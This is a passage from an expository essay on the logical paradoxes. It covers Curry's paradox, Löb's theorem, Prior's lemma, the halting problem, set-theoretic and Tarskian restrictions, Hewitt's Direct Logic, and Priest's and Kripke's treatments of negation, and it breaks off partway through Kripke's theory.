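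If every real number from 0 to 1 is a value, all these fractions are available, and we can add naive truth without inconsistency. But Bacon constructs a sentence equivalent to "for some number of nestings, this sentence implies an absurdity". If its value were below 1, enough nestings would raise the nested conditional to 1, so its value would be 1. If its value were 1, every nested conditional would have the value 0, and so would the sentence. No value fits if "some number" covers only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the theory avoids contradiction only by departing from the intended meaning of "number". It proves that some number has a certain property, although supposing this of any particular number leads to absurdity. Greg Restall had already found this defect, called ω-inconsistency, in 1992.

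The logic also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the paradoxes. Contraction fails in it only because ½ → ½ has the value 1, and Smith finds no clear argument for that entry in Łukasiewicz's work. If A and B are both unsettled, one would expect A → B to be unsettled too. The entry makes "if A then A" true for every A, but it also makes "if A then not A" true whenever A is unsettled.

### Löb's theorem

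In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether an arithmetic sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Gödel's result about a sentence that expresses its own unprovability does not settle this question.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, explain this with a simpler example that Henkin suggested. Let t be a term for the code of the sentence "t ≠ t, and t is the code of a provable sentence". Arithmetic refutes this sentence, since t = t. The formula "y ≠ t, and y is the code of a provable sentence" still holds of exactly the provable sentences, because the sentence it excludes is not provable. Henkin objected that such a formula picks out the right sentences but expresses a different proposition.

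Löb settled the question in 1955 for every formula that meets three conditions, and the usual formula for provability meets them. Below, ⊢ means provability in Peano arithmetic, and Prov⟨A⟩ is short for Prov(⟨A⟩).

- If ⊢ A, then ⊢ Prov⟨A⟩.
- ⊢ Prov⟨A → B⟩ → (Prov⟨A⟩ → Prov⟨B⟩).
- ⊢ Prov⟨A⟩ → Prov⟨Prov⟨A⟩⟩.

Löb's theorem is that if ⊢ Prov⟨P⟩ → P, then ⊢ P. The proof uses a sentence K such that ⊢ K ↔ (Prov⟨K⟩ → P). It runs almost parallel to Curry's paradox for the sentence E, which is equivalent to T⟨E⟩ → P:

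| Step | Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled conditional | T⟨E⟩ → (T⟨E⟩ → P), by release | Prov⟨K⟩ → (Prov⟨K⟩ → Prov⟨P⟩), by the three conditions |
| Contraction | T⟨E⟩ → P | Prov⟨K⟩ → Prov⟨P⟩ |
| Use of the hypothesis | None | Prov⟨K⟩ → P, since Prov⟨P⟩ → P |
| Fixed point | E | K |
| Applying the predicate | T⟨E⟩, by capture | Prov⟨K⟩, by the first condition |
| Modus ponens | P | P |

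Deriving the doubled conditional takes more steps for provability. Since K → (Prov⟨K⟩ → P) is a theorem, the first condition makes Prov⟨K → (Prov⟨K⟩ → P)⟩ a theorem too. Applying the second condition twice gives Prov⟨K⟩ → (Prov⟨Prov⟨K⟩⟩ → Prov⟨P⟩). By the third condition, Prov⟨K⟩ implies Prov⟨Prov⟨K⟩⟩, so we can replace the inner antecedent with Prov⟨K⟩ to get the doubled conditional Prov⟨K⟩ → (Prov⟨K⟩ → Prov⟨P⟩).

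Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to Prov⟨H⟩, so arithmetic proves Prov⟨H⟩ → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. Applied to "0 = 1", the theorem implies that arithmetic can prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" only if it proves 0 = 1. A consistent arithmetic therefore can't prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem differs from Curry's paradox in its hypothesis, Prov⟨P⟩ → P. Naive truth supplies T⟨P⟩ → P for every P, but arithmetic proves Prov⟨P⟩ → P only when it already proves P, so Löb's theorem does not lead to absurdity. Henkin also refereed Löb's paper, and noticed that the same method, applied to truth, gives a paradox in natural language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* quotes Johan van Benthem on the "strange anti-parallel" with Gödel, who had started from a paradox and arrived at a theorem.

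Many logicians conclude that the principle T⟨A⟩ ↔ A fails for some sentences, much as arithmetic fails to prove Prov⟨A⟩ → A for some sentences. Graham Priest objects in Inference (2021) that the two failures are different. If arithmetic is sound, every sentence of the form Prov⟨A⟩ → A is true, even when arithmetic can't prove it. Priest expects a good theory of arithmetic to prove all these truths, and contraction or modus ponens must fail in such a theory. Some inconsistent arithmetics prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic, and modus ponens fails in them for the conditional ¬A ∨ B.

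A less drastic way to obtain the missing truths is to add them to Peano arithmetic as axioms. But Prov then expresses provability in the old theory, and Löb's theorem applies again to provability in the new one. Priest's argument is therefore strongest for someone who thinks a single theory should be able to prove its own soundness.

### One lemma for "not" and "if"

Arthur Prior observed in 1955 that Russell's paradox relies only on properties that negation shares with the conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this observation into a generalised lemma. Let ⊙ be any operator that forms a sentence ⊙A from a sentence A, and suppose that it obeys two rules for some chosen P:

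- Clash: if ⊢ A and ⊢ ⊙A, then ⊢ P.
- Absorption: if A ⊢ ⊙A, then ⊢ ⊙A.

If a sentence M is interchangeable with ⊙M, the theory proves P:

1. M ⊢ M (identity)
2. M ⊢ ⊙M (from 1, by the fixed point)
3. ⊢ ⊙M (from 2, by absorption)
4. ⊢ M (from 3, by the fixed point)
5. ⊢ P (from 3 and 4, by clash)

When ⊙A is ¬A, clash is explosion and absorption is the narrow form of reductio. When ⊙A is A → P, clash is modus ponens and absorption is contraction for the conditional. Moh's example takes ⊙A to be A → (A → P), for which absorption holds in three-valued logic, although it fails there for ¬A and A → P. The lemma uses neither excluded middle nor double-negation elimination, so intuitionistic logic doesn't block the paradoxes.

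M is T⟨L⟩ in the liar paradox, R ∈ R in Russell's paradox, and kk in the short argument called the Kleene–Rosser paradox. But the proof Kleene and Rosser published in 1935 doesn't fit the lemma, because its fixed point is a supposed number equal to its own successor, and adding 1 is not an operation on statements.

The table lists the premises and some of the logicians who reject each one. Line numbers refer to the generalised lemma, and the first column of uses covers the liar, Russell's paradox and the short Kleene–Rosser argument.

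| Premise | Use with "not" | Use in Curry's paradox | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive truth, naive comprehension or untyped functions | Lines 2 and 4 | Lines 2 and 4 | Tarski for truth, Russell and Zermelo for sets, Church in 1940 for functions |
| Identity | Line 1 | Line 1 | Rohan French, and Carlo Nicolai with Lorenzo Rossi |
| Structural contraction | Within reductio, line 3 | Within contraction for the conditional, line 3 | Elia Zardini |
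| Conditional proof, or the matching rule for "not" | Line 3 | Line 3 | Hartry Field for both, Jc Beall in 2009 for "if" |
| Freedom to extend any correct proof | Line 4 | Line 4 | Fitch |
| Explosion | Line 5 | None | Priest, Beall and Hewitt |
| Modus ponens | None | Line 5 | Laura Goodship, and Beall in 2015 |
| Cut | Line 5 | Line 5 | Ellie Ripley |

Explosion and modus ponens are each used in only some of the paradoxes, so a logician who rejects just one of them blocks only those. Priest's best-known theory therefore rejects contraction for the conditional as well as explosion. Some logicians prefer to restrict contraction or the cut rule because sentences about their own validity produce another version of Curry's paradox, in which conditional proof is harder to reject.

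### The halting problem as a paradox

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose a program halt(p, i) returns 1 if program p halts on input i, and 0 if it runs forever. We can then write a program Q that halts on p if halt(p, p) is 0, and runs forever if halt(p, p) is 1. Given its own code, Q halts if and only if it doesn't, so halt can't exist.

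Weber and Cano-Jorge, in *A note on the logic of Turing’s halting paradox*, instead treat the existence of halt as a plausible principle, comparable to naive truth, and ask which rules of logic lead from it to paradox. The sentence "Q halts on its own code" is then a fixed point of negation. They derive triviality using cut, contraction and the rules for negation. They don't explicitly assume excluded middle, although Ross Brady, a logician who works on naive set theory, had relied on rejecting it. Brady's logics prove that Q halts if and only if it doesn't, but don't allow the further step to a contradiction.

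Weber and Cano-Jorge also give a version of the halting argument that replaces "not" with a conditional ending in "0 = 1". It derives 0 = 1 using the rules for "if", along with contraction and cut. Brady can still block this version by restricting conditional proof. So the halting argument, like the liar, has a counterpart that a change to negation does not block.

Halting, though, is probably not a paradox in the sense that the liar is. Apart from the argument itself, there is little reason to believe that the program halt exists, so its nonexistence is no harder to accept than the barber's. Weber and Cano-Jorge grant that the liar and the barber have the same form although only one of them is a problem. Accepting the contradiction would also have worse consequences here, because if Q both halts and doesn't halt on its own code, halt gives both 1 and 0 for that case, and 1 = 0 follows by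 the ordinary rules for identity.

### Priest's principle of uniform solution

Priest's principle of uniform solution is that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution. The principle is plausible, since a remedy that works for one paradox but not its close relatives probably doesn't address the cause. Applying it requires an account of what makes two paradoxes the same kind. If sharing a form were enough, a logician who rejects the halting program should also reject the liar's truth predicate.

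*What If?* (Priest, 2017) uses a test called the Inclosure Schema. A paradox passes if, from any suitable part of some totality, we can construct an object that seems to lie outside that part but inside the totality. Applied to the whole totality, the construction gives an object that is both inside and outside it. For the liar, the totality is the set of true sentences. Given a set x of true sentences, let s be the sentence "s is not in x". If s were in x, it would be true, and so not in x. Hence s is not in x, and since that is what s means, s is true. If x contains all the true sentences, s is both in x and not in x.

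In Curry's paradox, let x be a set of true sentences, and let s be the sentence "if s is in x, then P". Suppose that s is in x. Then s is true, so P follows. By conditional proof, s is true, and so belongs to the totality of true sentences. But the argument does not show that s lies outside x. Priest concludes that Curry's paradox is of a different kind and may have a different solution. On the theory he defended earlier, the liar sentence is both true and false, but a Curry sentence is not true when P is absurd.

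Beall replied that when P is false, we can show that s is outside x, because s is true and P would therefore be true if s were in x. Priest considers the added premise that P is false irrelevant, since Curry's argument works the same way whether P is true or false. He compares the case to a cubic equation whose leading coefficient is zero, which is quadratic but doesn't show that cubic equations in general are.

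The disagreement depends partly on where the liar paradox ends. If it ends with an arbitrary statement, it includes explosion and fits the generalised lemma exactly as Curry's paradox does. Priest ends it with the contradiction, and points out that the ancient Greeks found the liar paradoxical without knowing about explosion. That is good evidence about the liar's history, but a theory of truth must also prevent the step from contradiction to triviality, so it has to address the longer argument.

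Even if all the paradoxes covered by the generalised lemma are of one kind, the principle of uniform solution may not tell us which rule to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a solution need only show, for each paradox, that the operator breaks either clash or absorption. Priest's theory does this by rejecting explosion, which is a case of clash, and contraction for the conditional, which is a case of absorption. The suggestion is weaker if reductio and contraction for the conditional both seem valid for the same reason, such as a hidden use of structural contraction, as Zardini holds. Rejecting one and keeping the other would then need a special justification.

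Priest's *What If?* also explores a more uniform treatment, which reads every "if" in the paradoxes as ¬A ∨ B. Modus ponens then fails when A is both true and false, and this one failure blocks the derivation of triviality from both the liar and Curry's paradox. Priest preferred this treatment for sets, but saw no decisive reason to choose it over separate solutions for the paradoxes of truth.

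## Restricting the truth and set principles, and Hewitt's test of admissibility

Most mathematicians keep every rule of classical logic and restrict naive comprehension or naive truth. The four standard restrictions are Russell's types, Zermelo's separation axiom, Quine's stratified comprehension and Tarski's hierarchy of languages. Each also rules out some self-reference that never led to a contradiction. In Direct Logic, Carl Hewitt hoped to exclude less of it by testing propositions individually.

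### Types, separation and stratification

Russell published his theory of types in 1908. In its simplest form, individuals have type 0, sets of individuals have type 1, sets of those sets have type 2, and so on. The formula x ∈ y is grammatical only if the type of y is one higher than the type of x. This means x ∉ x is not a formula, so nobody can state the condition that defines Russell's set. Comprehension still holds for every condition that the grammar allows.

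The grammar also excludes harmless cases. There are more than five sets with more than five members, so the set of all such sets should be a member of itself. Nothing absurd follows from this, but type theory cannot express it. Type theory also duplicates familiar objects. If the number 2 is the set of all pairs, there is one 2 for pairs of individuals, another for pairs of sets of individuals, and so on.

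To deal with the liar, Russell sorted propositions into orders as well. A proposition about all propositions of order n has order n + 1, so it is not about itself. He applied the same idea to properties, which ruled out definitions that parts of ordinary mathematics depend on. For example, the least upper bound of a set of numbers is defined as the smallest of the set's upper bounds, which include the number being defined. Russell recovered such definitions with an extra assumption, the axiom of reducibility, which many logicians found ad hoc. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1925 that types without orders are enough to block the paradoxes about sets.

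Zermelo's separation axiom leaves the grammar alone. It provides the set {x ∈ z : φ(x)} for any condition φ, but only once we have a set z to select from. We can still use Russell's condition. Let r be {x ∈ z : x ∉ x}. Then

r ∈ r ↔ (r ∈ z ∧ r ∉ r).

If r were a member of z, this would be Russell's contradiction, so r is not a member of z. Since z could be any set, no set contains everything. Separation removes line 3 of the derivation of Russell's paradox, the step from R ∉ R to R ∈ R, because a set no longer qualifies for membership in R just by not belonging to itself.

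Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory therefore has no set of all sets, and no set of all sets with more than five members. A separate axiom, foundation, rules out sets that belong to themselves, but it plays no part in blocking the paradox. Peter Aczel showed in the 1980s that we can replace foundation with an axiom that provides a set whose only member is itself, and that the resulting theory is consistent if the original one is.

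Quine's New Foundations (1937) keeps the pattern of type theory in its conditions for forming sets, but doesn't divide objects into types. Foukzon's *Set Theory INC# Based on Intuitionistic Logic with Restricted Modus Ponens Rule* (2021) defines a condition as stratified if we can assign a natural number to each variable so that y's number is one more than x's wherever x ∈ y occurs, and the same as x's wherever x = y occurs. Only stratified conditions are guaranteed to determine sets. The condition x ∉ x is not stratified, because x's number would have to be one more than itself. But x = x is stratified, so New Foundations has a universal set, which is a member of itself.

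Stratification excludes other harmless conditions, such as that there are exactly n numbers from 1 to n. The natural proof is by induction, but the condition uses n both as a number and as a member of the set being counted, so it isn't stratified and induction doesn't apply. Barkley Rosser added the statement as an axiom, and Steven Orey proved in 1964 that New Foundations, if consistent, can't prove it.

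For decades nobody knew whether Quine's New Foundations was consistent. Ernst Specker showed in 1953 that it refutes the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use, and in 1969 Ronald Jensen proved the consistency only of a variant that allows many objects without members. Randall Holmes eventually found a consistency proof for New Foundations itself, and in 2024 Sky Wilshaw finished checking it by computer in the proof assistant Lean. Quine's restriction therefore blocks every paradox, provided the ordinary mathematics used in the proof is consistent.

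### Tarski's hierarchy

Tarski restricts truth by arranging languages in a hierarchy. The lowest language has no word for truth. The second adds a predicate true₀, which applies to sentences of the lowest language. The third adds true₁, which applies to sentences of the second, and so on. Each predicate obeys capture and release, but only for sentences of the languages below its own.

The diagonal lemma still provides a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not true₀". Since λ contains the word "true₀", it belongs to the second language, and true₀ doesn't apply to it. So λ is not true₀. That is what λ means, so λ is true₁. The liar derivation still proves λ, but it then needs capture to infer that λ is true₀, and capture for true₀ doesn't cover λ.

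In conversation, people use "true" without choosing a level, and sometimes no choice would work. In an example that Saul Kripke published in 1975, John Dean asserts that everything Richard Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each man's "false" would need a higher level than the other's, which is impossible. Yet if Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false, and we can then settle Dean's by checking what else Nixon said.

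Solomon Feferman complained that natural language is full of expressions that harmlessly refer to themselves, directly or indirectly, and that Tarski's framework excludes them all. Hewitt (2008), in *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic*, took up this complaint and looked for a rule that would exclude fewer of them.

### Theories that reason about themselves

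Hewitt designed Direct Logic for large software systems that contain contradictions. Different groups maintain the code, the documentation and the use cases, which are descriptions of how people will use and test a system. Finding and fixing every contradiction costs too much, so developers often leave known ones in place. Hewitt wanted computers to reason from such material anyway, and to reason about their own inferences without human help.

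Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22* provides a small example. Yossarian is a sane airman. Sane airmen have to fly, and airmen who have to fly do fly. But anyone who flies is crazy, crazy airmen don't have to fly, and sane airmen who don't have to fly don't fly. So Yossarian both flies and doesn't fly. Hewitt points out that in classical logic these rules also prove that the moon flies an aircraft. A computer that used them this way could not give a sensible answer to any question.

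Hewitt revised the paper for years. In the version of September 2009, the sign ⊢ belongs to the language of the theory, so ⊢ Ψ, the claim that the theory proves Ψ, is itself a proposition and can occur inside other propositions. Direct Logic also distinguishes propositions, which one can assert, from sentences, which are pieces of text in the format XML. Two operations connect them:

- Reification turns a proposition Ψ into a sentence, written ⌈Ψ⌉.
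- Abstraction turns a sentence s into a proposition, written ⌊s⌋.

Reification is like writing a claim down, and abstraction is like asserting what the text means. The intuitive principle that reifying a claim and then abstracting the result gives back an equivalent claim, ⌊⌈Ψ⌉⌋ ⇔ Ψ for every Ψ, is the naive truth principle in another form, because asserting ⌊s⌋ amounts to asserting that s is true.

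Direct Logic also contains the untyped lambda calculus, which makes fixed points easy to construct. Let f be a function from sentences to sentences. The fixed-point theorem provides a sentence Fix(f) such that

⌊Fix(f)⌋ ⇔ ⌊f(Fix(f))⌋.

The construction is the term WW from the lambda calculus, applied to texts. No coding is necessary, because functions can already take texts as arguments.

Hewitt keeps all these fixed points and restricts the round trip. The rule is that ⌊⌈Ψ⌉⌋ ⇔ Ψ holds if Ψ is admissible, and Ψ is admissible for a theory if, in that theory,

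¬Ψ ⊢ (⊢ ¬Ψ).

If an admissible proposition is false, its negation can therefore be inferred in the theory. Tarski sorts sentences by their vocabulary, but Hewitt's test depends on what can be inferred in the theory, so a self-referential proposition can still pass.

Direct Logic treats ordinary mathematics separately, in a classical part that has full reductio and "or"-introduction, and where the round-trip rule doesn't hold at all. Direct Logic's notation allows only sets formed by separation, "the set of all x in E such that Φ", where E is a set already given. The test of admissibility therefore has to deal with the liar and Curry's paradox, but not with Russell's set.

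### A proposition that passes the test

Statements like Goldbach's conjecture pass easily, and Hewitt uses one of this kind as an illustration. Let Ψ be Goldbach's claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To test it, we assume that it is false:

1. ¬Ψ (assumption)
2. Some even number n greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes (from 1).
3. A finite calculation shows this, since there are only finitely many pairs of numbers that add up to n.
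4. The theory can carry out any such calculation, so it proves that n is a counterexample.
5. ⊢ ¬Ψ (from 4)

The test requires only that any counterexample to the conjecture would show up in a finite check, so it doesn't depend on whether the conjecture is true.

Such a check refutes another of Goldbach's conjectures, that every odd number greater than 1 is a prime plus twice a square, counting 0 as a square. For example, 21 is 19 + 2 × 1². The nineteenth-century mathematician Moritz Stern found that 5777 is a counterexample. To confirm this, one subtracts 2 × 0², 2 × 1² and so on up to 2 × 53² from 5777 and finds that none of the 54 results is prime. Any theory with basic arithmetic can prove this and so refute the conjecture.

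The test is not symmetrical between Ψ and ¬Ψ. For ¬Ψ to be admissible, the provability of Goldbach's conjecture in the theory would have to be derivable there from the conjecture's truth. Checking finitely many even numbers cannot rule out an exception, so the argument above gives no reason to think that ¬Ψ is admissible.

### The step that blocks the liar

For the liar, let f be λs.⌈¬⌊s⌋⌉, which turns any text into a text that denies it. Let Liar be the proposition ⌊Fix(f)⌋.

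1. Liar ⇔ ⌊f(Fix(f))⌋ (fixed-point theorem)
2. Liar ⇔ ⌊⌈¬⌊Fix(f)⌋⌉⌋ (from 1, by applying f)
3. Liar ⇔ ⌊⌈¬Liar⌉⌋ (from 2, by the definition of Liar)
4. Liar ⇔ ¬Liar (from 3, by the round trip: **blocked unless ¬Liar is admissible**)

Line 3 is harmless because it only makes Liar equivalent to the result of writing down ¬Liar and reading it back. The paradox depends on line 4, from which reductio would prove ¬Liar and then Liar.

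The round trip in line 4 applies to ¬Liar, so ¬Liar is what we have to test. Putting it in place of Ψ gives ¬¬Liar ⊢ (⊢ ¬¬Liar), and cancelling the double negations gives

Liar ⊢ (⊢ Liar).

The assumption that Liar holds gives us nothing to calculate, unlike the assumption we made with Goldbach's conjecture, which gave us a number to check. So there is no obvious way to get from Liar to a proof of Liar.

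If we omit reification and abstraction, this construction is the short Kleene–Rosser term kk. Curry's paradox is blocked at the same step. With λs.⌈⌊s⌋ ⇒ P⌉ as f, we get a proposition C with C ⇔ ⌊⌈C ⇒ P⌉⌋. To remove the brackets, we need C ⇒ P to be admissible, so the theory would have to infer from C and ¬P that it proves both. Hewitt's restriction thus blocks the paradoxes without changing the rules for "not" or "if", provided these propositions fail the test.

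### What "presumably" covers

Hewitt says only that the paradoxical propositions are "presumably" not admissible, and this would be hard to prove. To show that ¬Liar is inadmissible, we would have to show that no derivation leads from Liar to ⊢ Liar. A trivial theory contains every derivation, so every proposition is admissible. Proving that even one proposition is inadmissible would therefore also prove that the theory is not trivial.

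The rules of the 2009 version actually point the other way. One of them, which Hewitt calls residuation, makes Ψ, Φ ⊢ Θ interchangeable with Ψ ⊢ (Φ ⊢ Θ). Another, soundness, goes from Φ ⊢ Θ to (⊢ Φ) ⊢ (⊢ Θ). A third, adequacy, makes it provable that an inference holds whenever it does hold. Let Θ be any theorem:

1. Liar, Θ ⊢ Liar (identity and weakening)
2. Liar ⊢ (Θ ⊢ Liar) (from 1, by residuation)
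3. Liar ⊢ ((⊢ Θ) ⊢ (⊢ Liar)) (from 2, by soundness)
4. Liar, (⊢ Θ) ⊢ (⊢ Liar) (from 3, by residuation)
5. Liar ⊢ (⊢ Liar) (from 4, since ⊢ Θ is a theorem by adequacy)

Line 5 is the test for ¬Liar, so ¬Liar passes. The argument doesn't depend on what Liar means, so every other proposition passes too, and the restriction has no effect.

The trouble comes from using ⊢ with two meanings. Residuation treats Φ ⊢ Θ as an ordinary conditional, which may depend on our current assumptions. The test of admissibility makes sense only if ⊢ Ψ means that the theory proves Ψ with no assumptions. In Peano arithmetic, where Prov has the second meaning, we can't in general infer Prov⟨A⟩ from the assumption A. To keep the test, Hewitt would have to give up, or at least weaken, residuation for propositions that contain ⊢.

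### The unprovability sentence

One self-referential proposition passes the test without any help from residuation. Let U be the fixed point we get from λs.⌈¬(⊢ ⌊s⌋)⌉, which turns a text into the claim that it is unprovable. As with the liar, the construction leads to

U ⇔ ⌊⌈¬(⊢ U)⌉⌋.

The last step requires ¬(⊢ U) to be admissible. Its negation is equivalent to ⊢ U, so the test is (⊢ U) ⊢ (⊢ (⊢ U)). This holds by adequacy, the principle that if the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. So ¬(⊢ U) is admissible, and U is equivalent to its own unprovability, like Gödel's sentence.

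In arithmetic, this leads to incompleteness. Hewitt derives incompleteness too, but also proves that every theory in Direct Logic is inconsistent, apart from the classical one. In a slightly shortened form, the proof is:

1. ⊢ U ⇔ ¬(⊢ U) (fixed point and admissibility)
2. (⊢ U) ⊢ ¬U (from 1)
3. ⊢ ¬(⊢ U) (from 2, by a form of reductio)
4. ⊢ U (from 1 and 3)
5. ⊢ (⊢ U) (from 4, by adequacy)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The reductio in line 3 is a special rule of Direct Logic, under which a proposition is unprovable if its provability entails its negation. Arithmetic has no such rule. It proves the counterpart of line 2, Prov⟨G⟩ → ¬G, but if it is consistent, it can't prove ¬Prov⟨G⟩, because it would then also prove G.

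Hewitt accepted the result, arguing that software engineers have no particular interest in U and that their theories already contain many contradictions that matter more to them. In a logic without explosion, a contradiction about U should not affect conclusions about code. He also thought the contradiction illustrated well how large systems become inconsistent, with sound arguments on both sides of a question. His defence depends entirely on the claim that Direct Logic lacks explosion.

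### How explosion comes back

Direct Logic gives up "or"-introduction and the broad form of reductio in order to avoid explosion. But Kao and Hewitt (2011), in *Two sources of explosion*, showed that adding either excluded middle or the narrow form of reductio to its basic rules brings explosion back. Their derivation from excluded middle takes nine lines. A variant uses only disjunctive syllogism and standard equivalences after line 3:

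1. A (assumption)
2. ¬A (assumption)
3. (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ ¬(A ∧ ¬B) (excluded middle)
4. A ∨ ¬(A ∧ ¬B) (from 3, since A ∧ ¬B includes A)
5. ¬(A ∧ ¬B) (from 2 and 4, by disjunctive syllogism)
6. ¬A ∨ ¬¬B (from 5, by De Morgan's law for "not both")
7. ¬¬B (from 1 and 6, by disjunctive syllogism)
8. B (from 7)

Direct Logic derives line 4 by distributing "or" over "and" and then dropping half of the result, although the line looks like "or"-introduction. B first appears in line 3, in an instance of excluded middle that we are free to choose. If A is "the keys are in the kitchen" and B is "Paris is in Peru", the contradiction about the keys again lets us prove that Paris is in Peru.

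Excluded middle is a theorem of the 2009 version of Direct Logic. It follows from the narrow form of reductio, which Hewitt kept because it seemed safe. Suppose ¬(C ∨ ¬C). By De Morgan's law, ¬C and ¬¬C both hold, so C and ¬C both hold. Direct Logic still allows inferring C ∨ ¬C when both disjuncts are available. The supposition therefore entails its own negation, so the narrow form of reductio refutes it.

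Kao and Hewitt don't discuss the 2009 version by name, but its rules include everything the derivation uses, so explosion holds in it. By Hewitt's theorem, each of its theories except the classical one is inconsistent, and therefore trivial. ¬Liar would be admissible in them even without the problem about residuation, because everything is provable.

Kao and Hewitt responded by keeping disjunctive syllogism, leaving out excluded middle, and replacing the narrow form of reductio with a weaker rule. In a later version of Hewitt's paper, proof by contradiction requires that a proposition imply a contradiction. Implication there is stronger than inference because it must also hold from the negation of the conclusion to the negation of the premise.

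Kao and Hewitt state without proof that the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't allow explosion, but the proof is short. None of these rules introduces a sentence letter that wasn't already in the premises, so p and ¬p never yield q. Excluded middle, by contrast, can introduce any letter. But the basic rules are too weak to prove anything without premises, even p ∨ ¬p. They also let a contradiction spread, because a theory that contains p, ¬p and, for some unrelated reason, p ∨ q still proves q.

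This proof covers only the basic rules, which leave out ⊢, abstraction and fixed points, the parts of Direct Logic that create the paradoxes. Nobody appears to have published a proof that the full system, repaired in this way, is non-trivial. Kao and Hewitt left open how much of classical logic one can keep without explosion.

### Orders for propositions

Hewitt later gave up testing propositions and changed the grammar instead. *Strong Types for Direct Logic* describes a version in which every proposition has an order, and "not provable" turns a proposition of order n into one of order n + 1. A fixed point would need both orders at once, so there is none. The operation behind Curry's paradox, which takes p to p ⇒ P, and the one behind Löb's theorem also always yield a proposition of higher order than p. The system also uses types to block the liar.

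This resembles Russell's use of orders in 1908 and has a similar drawback. A claim about the provability of all propositions must be limited to those of a particular order, and a proposition can't refer to its own provability even where this would be harmless. Feferman's complaint about Tarski therefore also applies to Direct Logic.

Hewitt also changed his position on inconsistency. In 2009 he accepted the contradiction about U as a feature of every theory outside classical mathematics. In the later paper, he argues that Gödel's sentence threatens mathematics itself and that types are needed to keep it out. He still wants a logic without explosion for software documentation, but relies on classical logic for the mathematics that all theories share. A contradiction there could make a computer accept any conclusion and so create a security hole.

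Hewitt supports the change by arguing that the diagonal lemma for texts produces a liar sentence when applied to an operation that takes the code of a sentence to that sentence's negation. No formula of a consistent arithmetic carries out that operation, so Hewitt makes the same mistake here as Yanofsky does about Löb's paradox. Gödel's sentence doesn't make Peano arithmetic inconsistent, so arithmetic doesn't need types to protect it. Types are needed in a system like Hewitt's, which lets a text turn back into an assertion.

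The typed system also contains a short proof of its own consistency. Suppose that mathematics is inconsistent, so that it proves Ψ ∧ ¬Ψ for some Ψ. By an axiom of the form (⊢ Φ) ⇒ Φ, whatever mathematics proves is true, so Ψ ∧ ¬Ψ is true. This is absurd, so mathematics is consistent. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic would become inconsistent if it had all the axioms of this form for its own provability. That argument doesn't apply to Hewitt's system because the system lacks the fixed point. The system also has uncountably many propositions (for instance, one for each real number), so its proofs can't all be written as strings of characters and no program can check every proof, even though the logic is meant for computers.

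The proof gives no reason to believe that the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system with the same axiom would also contain the proof. Hewitt's evidence for consistency is that the types block every known paradox, and people have been devising paradoxes for millennia. This is some evidence, but Church's 1932 system also blocked the paradoxes he had in mind, and three years later Kleene and Rosser proved it trivial using one he hadn't anticipated.

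## Changing the rules for negation

One can also keep every fixed point and naive truth, and change the rules for negation. The liar derivation without excluded middle proves both ¬T⟨L⟩ and T⟨L⟩ within eight lines, and explosion then yields every other sentence. Priest (1979), in *The logic of paradox*, accepts those eight lines but rejects explosion, so the liar sentence is both true and false. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, leaves the liar sentence without a truth value. On the usual version of Kripke's theory, explosion holds but excluded middle and reductio fail, so the derivation stops after line 3, before it has proved anything.

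### The Logic of Paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) defines a dialetheia as a true sentence whose negation is also true, and dialetheism as the view that there are some. Priest and Richard Routley coined the word in 1981 without agreeing on its spelling, so "dialethism" also appears in print. Dialetheists don't hold that every contradiction is true, and they need a logic without explosion to avoid that result. Priest uses the Logic of Paradox (LP), which Florencio Asenjo had published in 1966 as a "calculus of antinomies".

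In LP, a sentence can be only true (t), only false (f) or both (b). We get the truth tables by applying the ordinary conditions for truth and for falsity separately. ¬A is true if A is false, and false if A is true, so if A is both, ¬A is both. A ∧ B is true if A and B are true, and false if at least one of them is false, so if A is both and B is only true, A ∧ B is both. A ∨ B is true if at least one of A and B is true, and false if A and B are false.

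| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t |
| t | f | f | f | t |
| b | t | b | b | t |
| b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b |
| f | t | t | f | t |
| f | b | t | f | b |
| f | f | t | f | f |

An inference is valid if its conclusion has the value t or b whenever all its premises do.

Suppose a sentence always has the same value as the statement that it is true. L is equivalent to ¬T⟨L⟩, so T⟨L⟩ must have the same value as its own negation. The column for ¬A allows this only when the value is b, so we can assert both L and ¬L.

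To refute explosion, let A be L and let B be "Paris is in Peru", which is only false. A and ¬A both have the value b, so the premises are true, but B is not. A ∨ B also has the value b, so the premises of disjunctive syllogism, A ∨ B and ¬A, are true while its conclusion, B, is not. "Or"-introduction is still valid, so LP rejects only the second step of Lewis's derivation of explosion.

LP loses some classical inferences but no theorems. *Generating proof systems for three-valued propositional logics* (2024) notes that LP's tautologies are exactly the classical ones. To see why, suppose that some assignment of values makes a sentence false and not also true. If we change every b assigned to its letters to t, the sentence stays false, so it wasn't a classical tautology either. The law of non-contradiction, ¬(A ∧ ¬A), is therefore a theorem of LP. When A is the liar sentence, this theorem is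 both true and false. Priest thus holds that all contradictions are false and that some are also true.

### Kripke's stages

Kripke uses rules that Stephen Kleene devised for functions that may have no value. The tables are the same as Priest's, with "undefined" in place of b, but only sentences with the value t are assertible. "Snow is white or L" is true because its first part is true, whereas "Snow is black or L" is undefined.

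The remaining task is to determine which sentences the word "true" applies to. Kripke imagines explaining the word to someone who doesn't yet understand it. We tell this person to call a sentence true exactly when they can assert the sentence itself, and to deny that it is true exactly when they can deny the sentence. Consider how they would deal with four sentences:

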